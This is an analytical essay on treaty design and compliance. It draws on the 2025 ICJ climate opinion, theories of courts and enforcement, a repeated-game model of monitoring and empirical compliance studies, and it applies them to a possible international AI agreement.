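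### The 2025 climate opinion

The International Court went much further on climate change. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the judges answered two questions from the General Assembly about states' duties to protect the climate and the legal consequences of breaching them.

The judges rejected some states' argument that the Paris Agreement lets each country decide what to put in its climate plan. Under Article 4, each new plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The drafters avoided "shall" here, but the judges still read "will" as prescriptive. They concluded that each party must do its utmost, and that all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

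The 1.5°C figure comes as much from review meetings as from the treaty. The Paris text commits the parties to staying "well below" 2°C and to pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C. Decisions the parties adopted at conferences in 2021 and 2023 put more weight on 1.5°C, and the judges treated these decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. Diplomats who negotiate the closing text of a review conference may therefore be changing what the treaty legally requires.

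Carrying out a plan remains a duty of conduct, but the judges held that a party must take measures "reasonably capable" of achieving its target, and that the standard is stringent. A party can therefore breach the agreement by taking inadequate measures, which French legal scholars still considered debatable in 2020. It can also breach the agreement by failing to regulate private emitters with due diligence.

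Several states argued that the Paris Agreement's own procedures, including a compliance committee that Article 15 describes as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", had replaced the general law on breach. The judges disagreed because the committee cannot settle disputes, provide remedies or determine whether a state is responsible. The general law therefore applies in full, but a state owes reparation only for damage that an injured state can trace to its breach with enough certainty, and an uninjured party can't claim compensation for itself.

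Governments may choose a weak committee to avoid legal confrontation, but the fewer powers they give it, the easier it is for a judge to conclude that the ordinary law of breach still applies.

The opinion adds that a "competent court or tribunal" could order a state with an inadequate plan to adopt a better one. Few courts would have jurisdiction, since hardly any state has opted in to binding dispute settlement under the climate treaties.

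### Does leaving out a dispute clause keep courts out?

No state in these cases obtained an order requiring another to perform a treaty duty when the treaty itself gave no court jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands came closest, relying on Britain's optional-clause declaration for jurisdiction, and lost by one vote. But judges have repeatedly interpreted such treaties, and litigants have used other laws to get much the same result.

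Advisory opinions are the most open route to a court because they need no state's consent. A state can also sue under a different treaty. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gases absorbed by the ocean count as marine pollution, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, unlike the Paris Agreement, provides for compulsory dispute settlement on most subjects. A state that can't sue over a weak climate plan might therefore bring a similar complaint about marine pollution.

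Judges can also draw on customary law, which binds states without a treaty. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) highlights that the Court rejected the argument that the climate treaties take precedence in defining states' duties. All states have a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, so a country that leaves those treaties still has that duty. Whether a similar duty covers harm from AI systems is an open question.

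Domestic courts have gone furthest in giving such provisions effect. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands over its emissions target. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts apply as law, and did not enforce the climate treaties directly. But they used the UN climate convention, which gave Urgenda no right to sue, along with decisions of its conferences and scientific reports, to work out how much the state had to do.

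These cases are few, and they come from areas with determined campaigners. Most treaties never lead to a lawsuit, but an AI agreement probably would, given how much public concern the technology already causes.

### Do such rulings strengthen treaties or deter states?

On the optimistic reading, judges give vague promises legal content. Le Moli argues in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement* that the 2025 opinion renews the agreement's role in a way that better reflects its spirit. Governments at a review meeting can now measure a national plan against a legal standard, where before they could only express disappointment.

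Roberts argued the opposite in *Medellín*. He reasoned that if judges could decide years later which treaties to enforce, senators would not know what they were voting for. Ratifying such a treaty would be like "writing a blank check to the judiciary", and the uncertainty could make it harder for the United States to join agreements.

States have withdrawn from or limited courts' jurisdiction after unwelcome cases. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it. In March 2005, a year after *Avena*, it withdrew from the protocol that had let Mexico sue. Britain narrowed its own acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after the Marshall Islands case. But the United States stayed in the consular convention, and Britain stayed in the NPT. In October 2018, however, the Court ordered the United States to stop blocking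 humanitarian exports to Iran, under a 1955 friendship treaty, and the US government announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

The American departure from the UN climate convention is weaker evidence because, although it came after the 2025 opinion, the government had begun leaving the Paris Agreement six months before that opinion. No one can count the treaties that states declined to sign because they feared being taken to court. This evidence suggests that litigation mostly drives states away from courts, and its effect on their willingness to make binding promises is unclear.

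### What drafters can do

The judges in the climate proceedings looked for a "discernible intention" to displace the general rules on responsibility for breach and found none. Drafters could express that intention by stating that the compliance procedure is the only permitted response to a violation. In an agreement without a court, this would be a mistake because it would also rule out countermeasures. It would be better to exclude courts and state that the general rules on responsibility still apply.

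Governments that mainly fear compensation claims can exclude those separately, but the exclusion needs to cover the whole treaty. When states adopted the Paris Agreement, they also adopted a decision that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for "any liability or compensation". The judges read this as applying only to that article.

Drafters can also settle in advance what legal effect a review meeting's decisions have. The treaty could provide that a decision counts as an agreed interpretation only if the parties label it as one. Diplomats could then write ambitious closing statements without accidentally changing anyone's legal duties, and could still tighten a rule when they meant to.

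States can guard against surprise lawsuits by requiring notice and negotiations before a case is filed. In *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom*, the International Court of Justice confirmed that neither is necessary when it hears a case under optional-clause declarations, unless one of the declarations requires it. The safest place for such a condition is therefore each state's own declaration.

The parties could also promise not to vote for a request for an advisory opinion, but the General Assembly's other members could still outvote them. Precise wording is better protection, because a numerical limit on training compute or a fixed date for a report would leave judges much less to interpret than "highest possible ambition" did.

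Barring direct use of the agreement in domestic courts would help, but it would not have stopped Urgenda, whose case rested on human rights law. If someone argues that a dangerous AI system threatens the right to life, national judges in Europe will probably consult an AI treaty in a similar way.

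## Theories of why states make binding promises without courts

Governments usually make agreements that a court can't enforce, whereas a company that depends on a supplier's promise will normally want an enforceable contract. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman (2002) surveyed 100 treaties and found only 20 that obliged the parties in advance to let a neutral third party resolve their disputes. Twelve of those were bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors.

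Two common explanations for why states leave courts out of binding agreements are that governments want to keep control of their disputes and that they fear losing. The law professor Guzman finds both unconvincing in *The Design of International Agreements* (2005). He argues that parties to a treaty with a dispute clause can still negotiate a settlement whenever they like, even after a case has begun, and that a state that signs many treaties can expect its wins and losses to even out. The second argument is weaker for a treaty on nuclear weapons or frontier AI, where one loss could outweigh many wins.

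### Why a court can cost more than it is worth

Guzman's own explanation starts with what happens after a breach. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages to the other company, so one side gains what the other loses. States almost never pay each other damages. A state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, so other governments trust its promises less and offer less in return for them. If Russia violated an arms agreement with the United States, it would have a harder time reaching later agreements with countries around the world, but the United States would gain almost none of what Russia lost.

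A court makes this loss bigger because everyone learns from a formal ruling who broke the treaty. The bigger loss deters some breaches, but others will still happen, and those leave the two states jointly worse off than they would have been without the court. When they negotiate, neither state knows which of them will break the treaty, so both have a reason to keep the penalty down.

Guzman illustrates this with two countries that sign an environmental agreement. For simplicity, he assumes that they either both comply, for a payoff of 5 each, or both violate, for a payoff of 0. Without a tribunal they comply half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 2.5. With a tribunal, each violator also loses 2 through damage to its reputation.

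- If the tribunal raises the chance of compliance to 60%, each country can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, and both are better off without it.
- If it raises the chance to 70%, each can expect 2.9, and both want it.

The break-even point is about 64%, so a tribunal has to change behaviour quite a lot to be worth having. It is not worthwhile where states expect breaches that no ruling would prevent.

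Guzman's theory doesn't by itself explain why states would accept a binding treaty with intrusive monitoring and still refuse a court. It applies the same reasoning to courts, to monitoring and to the choice of a treaty over a political commitment, since all three make a breach more damaging to the state that commits it. The most likely explanation is that monitoring benefits states more than a court would. Monitoring lets a state find out that its rival is cheating in time to protect itself, which is a large benefit even if nobody's reputation suffers. Once both sides know the facts, a judge may add little deterrence.

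Guzman also concedes that sanctions aren't always a net loss. A government that retaliates against a trade violation may gain support at home, even if its citizens pay more for imports. And the argument assumes that states won't agree to pay damages, which Guzman calls a puzzle in its own right.

### Softer law, shallower duties and weaker review

Political scientists have put more weight on what states don't yet know when they negotiate. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, rate law on three scales they had proposed with colleagues: obligation, precision and delegation. Law that rates high on all three is "hard", and it gets softer as any rating falls. By this definition, a binding treaty without a court is partly soft. Guzman, in contrast, reserves "soft law" for agreements that fall short of being treaties.

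According to Abbott and Snidal, hard law makes promises more credible, but softer forms are easier to agree on, intrude less on sovereignty, and help governments with different interests compromise. Softer law is especially useful when states don't understand a problem well enough to foresee what a strict legal arrangement would commit them to. Giving a third party the power to decide is one of the biggest concessions a government can make. *The design of dispute settlement procedures in international agreements*, by Koremenos and Betz, points out that if this is right, the question is why states ever accept courts.

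Guzman doubts that flexibility is a good reason for soft law. Every state wants its own promises to be flexible and its partner's to be firm, and an agreement that either can easily escape is less valuable to both. States that worry about the future can write an escape clause for specified emergencies, or make the rules easy to amend, without weakening the whole agreement. Guzman later accepted a narrower version of the argument in *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010), which allows that states may sensibly choose soft law when they are unsure whether today's rules will still be desirable tomorrow and want some states to be able to adjust expectations. Frontier AI fits that description well, though a technical annex that the parties can update would deal with much of the same problem.

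Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three choices that people often run together:

- **Legal form:** whether the agreement is binding.
- **Depth:** how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.
- **Review:** how strong its arrangements are for monitoring compliance and responding to breaches.

Raustiala expects trade-offs among an agreement's legal form, the depth of its commitments and the strength of its review. A government that would promise a steep cut in a political declaration may agree only to a modest one in a treaty, or may insist on weaker review. Campaigners often treat binding form as the main goal, so they can end up with a treaty that lacks much of what they wanted in it.

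Negotiators can also offer to leave out a court as a concession. A government that objects to a demanding, binding duty might accept it if no judge could rule on it, and the agreement could then remain both binding and demanding. But the government might equally accept the treaty without a court and still insist on a shallow duty. Raustiala's scheme helps identify what to look for in a draft, but it can't predict which of these will happen.

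States sometimes leave out a court because the agreement doesn't need one, not as a concession. In a conference paper on what states leave out of agreements, Koremenos (2011) gives three possible reasons for an omission: the problem may not call for the provision, another feature may serve the same purpose, or states may deliberately leave it out even though it would be useful. For example, very precise wording can make a procedure for settling disputes about interpretation unnecessary. But even a precise cap on training compute wouldn't settle a dispute about whether a secret training run took place, because that dispute is about facts, not meaning.

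### Help or punishment

One explanation for why states comply with treaties when no court can compel them is that they mostly intend to keep them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, made this argument in the early 1990s. Political scientists call their position the *managerial* school because it treats breaches as problems to manage rather than offences to punish.

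Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, start from the assumption that states generally comply with their treaties, and they acknowledge that nobody can prove this by counting cases. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Officials don't have time to reassess the pros and cons of every rule, so they follow the established one unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. Treaties also emerge from long negotiations within and between governments, which tend to produce terms the parties can accept. And governments, like people, generally feel some obligation to obey the law.

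Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes breach agreements because they decide to cheat, but they think three other causes are more common.

**Ambiguity.** The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted tests of missile-defence "components". When the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based system, a special Pentagon legal unit checked each test against its own detailed rules. It approved, for example, items too low-powered to work as a component. But the rules were secret, and outsiders couldn't necessarily observe the limits they relied on. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A government that asked others to trust its AI developers' internal safeguards would face the same difficulty.

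A state may break a promise because it lacks the capacity to keep it. Any state can refrain from exploding a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but controlling what private companies do takes laws, inspectors and money. Even rich countries can fail at it. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls.

Large social and economic changes take years, so a state moving toward compliance may look like a violator if checked too early.

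If these are the usual causes, a court is the wrong tool for most breaches. The parties would do better to clarify the rule, pay for technical help or allow more time. Chayes and Chayes also think treaties can survive a fair amount of non-compliance, much as American police tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit. The acceptable amount depends on the stakes and is smaller where national security is involved.

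Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but they dispute the conclusion that enforcement doesn't matter. Governments that can't enforce a demanding treaty may simply sign an easy one and then comply with it. The paper gives the example of a school board member who hears few mistakes from orchestras in her own district, which cut rehearsals, and few in a district that didn't. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

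This is a selection problem, because states choose the treaties that make up their compliance record. We therefore can't infer from a high compliance rate whether states would keep a harder promise without the threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues use a model of a tariff agreement to show why depth matters. Both countries start with tariffs of 100%. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each gains from cheating, and the harsher the punishment must be to deter it. A 5% cut holds if the other side responds to cheating by returning to high tariffs for two periods. Even a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

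The paper then finds that many real treaties were shallow. The second US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The paper concedes that three later treaties made deep cuts in missiles, conventional forces and strategic weapons without any provisions for enforcement. It argues that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That argument is less convincing for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended. The threat of rebuilding the missiles may also have deterred cheating, although the treaty didn't mention it.

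Oil tankers offer a better test, because both schools cite them as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships routinely exceeded the limits. Governments then began requiring separate tanks for ballast, the water an empty tanker carries for stability, to keep that water from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive, but nearly every owner installed them. The managerial school credits transparency, since a tank is much easier to check than a discharge at sea. Downs and colleagues point out that port officials could also detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

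Both features probably mattered, and neither required an international court. Downs and colleagues count trade retaliation, links to other negotiations and action by a single government as enforcement, and they suspect that decentralised methods like these work best. They concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they deny that talking is enough when the gains from cheating are large.

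Simmons, in a review of research on treaty violations, notes that the argument between schools has since given way to empirical work. Statistical studies have tried to separate the effect of treaties from the kind of states that join them, but she notes that the available methods are imperfect. In the meantime, it is sensible to choose between the theories according to what an agreement requires. Chayes and Chayes have the better advice for an AI agreement that requires governments to file reports, because most failures will probably come from confusion or a shortage of staff. If the agreement requires a government to give up a model that could put it ahead of its rivals, the advice of Downs and colleagues is better.

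### A repeated game without a court

A simple model shows how a deep promise can hold between two states that have only each other to enforce it. In every period, each state chooses between restraint and racing ahead. The payoffs to a state in one period are:

- R = 3 if both show restraint
- P = 1 if both race
- T = 5 if it cheats while the other shows restraint

In a single round, each state would be tempted to cheat. But the game repeats indefinitely, and each state weights next period's payoff at d = 0.9 relative to this period's. If a state cheats, the other detects it with probability p at the end of the period. Once cheating is detected, both states race permanently. Otherwise, restraint continues.

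A state that always shows restraint gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d), or 30. A state that cheats once gets T now. From the next period on it gets P for ever if the other side caught it, and R for ever if not. Cheating is therefore worth:

T + d[pP + (1 − p)R]/(1 − d)

Restraint holds if it is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

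p ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

With these numbers the threshold is about 0.11. Cheating gains the state 2 immediately, but if the other side detects it, the state loses 2 in every later period, a total loss worth 18 today. A 1-in-9 chance of losing 18 just offsets a gain of 2. The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat repeatedly, since it faces the same choice each time.

So even poor monitoring can support restraint, provided that both sides value the future and the gains from cheating are modest. If the payoff from cheating, T, is 11, the immediate gain rises to 8 and the threshold to about 0.44. If T is more than 21, the gain exceeds 18 and even certain detection won't deter cheating. Downs and colleagues make this point about depth when they argue that the more a state gives up by keeping its promise, the more capable the other side must be of detecting cheating and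 responding to it.

The model contains no court, so only detection and the response to it deter cheating. A court could still help by changing one of the model's numbers, for example if a ruling also made a cheater lose trade or allies. But a judgment that neither reveals new facts nor changes how anyone responds would not change the threshold.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain that states often refuse close monitoring because the information that shows they are complying may also help a rival attack them. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the base is and how well it is defended. If no arrangement can show one side enough without exposing the other too much, there will be no agreement, even though both would prefer restraint to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors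 after the 1991 Gulf War, in interwar rivalries and in the Cold War.

Suppose that in this game, monitoring exposes each state to risks that lower its payoff by 1 per period for as long as the agreement lasts. Restraint is then worth only 2 and cheating 4, since the cheater is exposed too. A state that cheats still gains 2 at once, but it now loses only 1 per period once the agreement ends, so the chance of detection needed to sustain the agreement doubles to about 0.22. Closer monitoring therefore raises both the chance of detection and the chance that the agreement needs. For AI, the exposed secrets might include a model's design or the weak points of a data centre's security. How much a reviewer could detect without seeing them is a technical question.

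### Where the model fails

The most serious problem is that punishment may come too late. The model assumes that after detection both sides start the race level, so the cheater's payoff falls back to P = 1. But a state that has cheated successfully may start well ahead. If its lead gives it a payoff of 3 or more in every later period, it loses nothing when the agreement collapses, and even certain detection will not deter it. With most weapons, a rival that finds out in time can build its own. Some people fear that a sufficiently advanced AI system would give its owner a lead that others could never close, for instance because the system could speed up the development of its successors. If they are right, detecting the finished system would be useless, so monitoring has to catch preparations for a breach.

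The model also assumes that nobody is ever wrongly accused, but real evidence is often ambiguous. Chayes and Chayes observe that the United States charged the Soviet Union with arms control violations every year, and that with one exception, a radar station in Siberia, a detached observer couldn't readily have said who was right. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each period that one side mistakes innocent activity for cheating and starts the race. An agreement between two states that never cheat would then last, on average, only about 20 periods. This makes the agreement worth less to both states, so they have less to lose by cheating. To deter cheating, the chance that it leads to a race must then be about 0.21 instead of 0.11.

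A milder response, in which the two states race for five periods after an accusation and then return to restraint, would make false alarms much less damaging. But it would also punish real cheating less, and without any false alarms the threshold would be about 0.27. A response lasting a single period wouldn't deter cheating at all, even with perfect detection.

Consultation can improve on the model's automatic response. If the accused state can explain a suspicious building or open it to visitors, the accuser may be able to tell an innocent explanation from a bad one before it retaliates. The methods of Chayes and Chayes can therefore be useful even when some states cheat deliberately. But consultation takes time, and a state trying to build a decisive lead will be glad to keep talking. An agreement would need to stop the disputed activity during the talks, or set a date after which the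 other parties may respond without waiting for an answer.

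## Statistical studies and survey experiments on legal form and compliance

Theorists disagree about how much a court adds to a binding promise, and the question is partly empirical. Researchers have counted the provisions in treaties, compared states that joined a treaty with states that didn't, and tested public opinion in experiments.

### How often states leave courts out

Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half had any provision for resolving disputes. Random sampling keeps famous treaties from dominating the count, but the category is broad, since a clause that only requires the parties to negotiate can qualify. Guzman's survey of treaties found that clauses committing states in advance to a neutral third party are rarer.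 A government that proposes an AI treaty without a court is therefore following normal practice, though neither count measures how well states complied with their agreements.

Even trade agreements contain many promises that their dispute panels can't enforce. In *Beyond the WTO?*, Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir (2009) read 28 trade agreements, 14 signed by the European Community and 14 by the United States, and sorted their contents into 52 policy areas. For each area an agreement covered, they judged whether a complaining state could successfully invoke the provisions in dispute proceedings. In areas outside the WTO's mandate, such as labour standards and human rights, they judged that it could not in 230 of 310 instances in the European agreements, compared with 11 of 82 in the American ones.

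An entry could fail because its wording was too vague, as with "the parties shall cooperate", or because the agreement expressly ruled out dispute settlement. Only in the second case have states made a firm promise and excluded it from arbitration. The European failures came largely from vague wording. Most of the American ones were express exclusions, because all seven American agreements that covered competition policy barred dispute proceedings on it. The large European total is therefore a poor measure of how often states make firm promises that no tribunal can enforce. Horn and colleagues also had to rely on their own reading of the wording, and they did not examine whether the parties complied.

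### Do treaties change behaviour or attract states that would comply anyway?

The most useful statistical dispute about compliance concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. A member government that accepts Article VIII must let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other routine transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but binding and permanent. The IMF can cut off loans to a government that breaks this commitment, but it has rarely done so and prefers persuasion during regular consultations. This is fairly close to a binding duty with diplomatic verification, although the IMF's Executive Board can interpret the rule authoritatively and approve temporary exceptions.

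*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) compares IMF members that had accepted Article VIII with members that hadn't, using yearly data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. It adjusts for economic conditions and how recently a country had last restricted payments. A country that had accepted had an estimated 69% chance of imposing restrictions, against 87% for an otherwise identical country that hadn't. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restrictions and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

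Simmons attributes the gap to reputation, since a government that breaks a formal promise loses investors' trust. Pressure from the IMF is a less likely explanation, because countries borrowing from it were more likely to restrict payments. Not every country kept the promise. The Dominican Republic had accepted Article VIII but still imposed restrictions in all 31 years of the data.

The main weakness of this comparison, as von Stein (2005) argues in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, is that countries chose whether to accept Article VIII. Those that accepted may have been the ones that already intended to keep payments free, in which case comparing them with the others would reveal little about the effect of accepting. The IMF made this more likely by urging countries to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with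 restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the last few years before they did so.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as economic growth, but nobody has a good measure of how committed a government is to open markets. Von Stein therefore reanalysed the same data with three linked equations. One predicts whether a country accepts Article VIII. The other two predict whether it restricts payments, one for countries that accepted and one for countries that didn't. Each equation includes an error term, which stands for everything the researcher hasn't measured.

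Unmeasured differences don't distort the comparison if the errors in the acceptance equation are unrelated to the errors in the other two equations. For countries that had accepted, the estimated correlation between these errors was −0.53, which means that the unmeasured factors that made these countries more likely to accept also made them less likely to restrict payments. For the other countries, the estimate was −0.34 but too uncertain to rule out zero.

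After this correction, accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect in later years. Von Stein attributes between 31% and 95% of the standard model's estimated effect to selection. On this view, the governments that accepted Article VIII were mostly those that were going to comply anyway.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing governments and also restrain them later, when keeping the promise becomes inconvenient. They added that a government that improves its policies before accepting a treaty may be doing so because of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, pointing out that countries behaved best in the year they accepted and worse afterwards, which is odd if they were trying to build a reputation.

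Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in von Stein's acceptance equation marks the years after a country has accepted. It therefore predicts acceptance perfectly in those years, and the standard method can't then produce reliable estimates. Von Stein had also changed other parts of the original model, including how it handles the time since the last restrictions. When Simmons and Hopkins held those choices constant, correcting for selection reduced the first-year effect only from about 14 points to 10. The corrected second-year effect was 13 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from about −4 to 29, so the effect could be zero or as large as the one Simmons first reported.

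Simmons and Hopkins then matched observations from countries that had accepted with similar ones from countries that hadn't, and found an effect close to the original. But matching only makes countries alike in ways that researchers have measured, so it doesn't resolve von Stein's main concern. Since both sides find an effect in the first year, it is reasonable to believe that the promise made some difference then, but it is unclear how long the effect lasted. Neither group of countries faced a court, so the studies can show that a binding promise works without one, but not how much a court would have added to its effect.

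Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) dealt with the same problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, which tests whether joining the NPT makes a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons. States that never wanted the bomb had little reason to stay out of the treaty, so simply comparing members with non-members would exaggerate its effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments, and adjusted for it. NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

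This is encouraging for a treaty with no court clause, but few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases could heavily influence the result. A state's record on other treaties is only an indirect sign of whether it wants the bomb. And since membership brings IAEA inspections for states without nuclear weapons, the comparison can't separate the effect of the legal promise from that of the inspections.

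### Enforcement in a synthesis of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but most others did not. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make those other treaties more effective.

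The team used "enforcement" narrowly, to mean financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary by Hoffman's research group. Governments can impose either without a judge, so the finding does not necessarily support using courts. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This counts against an agreement that relies on review meetings and attaches no consequences to their findings.

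The team also looked at when treaties had their effects. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, an organisation that campaigns for global democracy, Hoffman reported that ratification had much smaller effects and that entry into force had none. The researchers conclude that successful treaties work mainly by spreading norms among governments, not through longer-term legal processes. Since a treaty binds its parties only when it enters into force, the finding challenges the view that binding form has much effect by itself. However, governments may change their policies before entry into force because they know they will soon be bound.

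Selection also affects these results, because negotiators don't attach sanctions to treaties at random. They may find sanctions easiest to agree on when the parties already intend to comply. Trade treaties also differ from human rights treaties in many ways besides enforcement, including how quickly a partner can retaliate. More than 250,000 treaties exist, but the pooled studies covered only 53, according to an interview with Hoffman (Nautilus, *Do international treaties work?*). With so few, a moderate benefit from transparency could easily go undetected.

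### Who does the checking

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, maintains a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examined 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, dated between 1959 and 2015. The parties' own inspectors carried out 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95%). In multilateral agreements, the parties' inspectors carried out 53%, a body created by the treaty 26%, and an existing outside organisation 21%.

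*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) combines the last two groups and reports that 47% of multilateral mechanisms use institutional inspectors. It counts 33 treaties in the dataset, whereas Chennery's team and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) count 31. The figure of 31 is more likely, since two of the three teams report it. The difference doesn't affect the percentages, which are shares of the same 99 mechanisms.

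Institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for *challenge inspections*, which a state can demand when it suspects a breach, but only 21% of all mechanisms. A plausible reason is that neither state will trust the other's inspectors after an accusation. Drafters of an AI agreement could therefore let governments do the routine checks and call in a neutral team when one state accuses another.

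Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found ten clauses in the database that forbid interfering with national technical means, such as spy satellites, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They suggest that states will use similar tools of their own to monitor AI, for instance by tracking chips or electricity use. A multilateral AI treaty that protected such monitoring would have no precedent in these data.

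A treaty can use international inspectors and still leave governments to judge compliance, so the percentages don't show how common diplomatic verification is. A treaty with ten mechanisms also counts ten times, so a few detailed agreements between Washington and Moscow could account for much of the bilateral figure.

Wan and colleagues scored whole treaties from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, a US–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, scored highest at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. Wan's team thinks political conditions explain the exceptions to this pattern better than the danger of the weapons does. The ranking depends partly on the team's choice of weights, which favour treaties with many mechanisms and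 deep access. The scores measure how much checking a treaty provides for, not whether its parties complied.

The teams draw different lessons for AI from these data. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI labs, and build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén's team thinks bilateral arrangements will be insufficient and proposes a purpose-built inspectorate. The data can't settle this disagreement because they record what states chose, not whether it worked. Andersson Sundén's team acknowledges that AI inspectors would face a harder task than many of their predecessors. The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks, so inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is, not just whether a banned substance is present.

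### Experiments on public opinion

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide at random which information each person receives. In *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs* (2008), the political scientist Michael Tomz asked people about a foreign policy and told only some of them, chosen at random, that the policy would violate a treaty. Those people were less willing to support it, and because they were chosen at random, the information about the treaty is the most likely reason.

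Survey respondents were reacting to a brief description, whereas in a real dispute a government would deny the breach or claim that an exception applied, and voters would hear both sides. Public opinion is also only one influence on what governments do, and a weak one in many countries without free elections.

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports experiments on national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement, which relies on countries criticising governments that fail to keep their climate promises. Foreign criticism increased public support for compliance. It worked better when the government had partly complied than when it had done nothing, and the government could weaken the effect by defending itself.

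If the same pattern held for AI, criticism at a review meeting would help most with governments that were falling somewhat short and least with those that ignored the agreement. But Americans already had well-established views on climate policy, and opinions about a limit on training compute might be easier to change in either direction. The experiments also studied the Paris Agreement as it is, so they can't show whether criticism would be more effective if a court had confirmed the breach.

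### A comparison that would isolate the effect of a court

To measure what a court adds to compliance, researchers would need to keep the duty, the monitoring and the states the same and change only whether a court can rule. The studies of Article VIII and the NPT compare states that took on an obligation with states that didn't. Hoffman's synthesis compares treaties that differ in subject and membership as well as in enforcement. Tomz's experiment varied whether people knew about a treaty, but not what a court could do about a violation.

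The consular convention at issue in *Medellín* offers a better comparison. When the United States left the court protocol in 2005, it still had to inform arrested foreigners of their consular rights, but countries that had accepted the protocol could no longer sue under it. Researchers could compare how often American police informed nationals of those countries and nationals of other countries, before and after 2005. If compliance worsened for the first group relative to the second, the loss of the ability to sue would be a likely cause.

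This design compares the same police forces under the same duty, which removes much of the selection problem. But police officers may not know which countries could sue, and the lawsuits that led the United States to leave also drew attention to the duty. Researchers would need arrest records that show both nationality and whether the police gave the notice.

Researchers could also test whether compliance by Malaysia and Vietnam improved when their temporary exemption from CPTPP dispute panels ended. The treaty fixed the end date in advance, so no dispute caused the change. But both countries had the exemption period to amend their laws, and their compliance might have improved just as much without the prospect of a panel.

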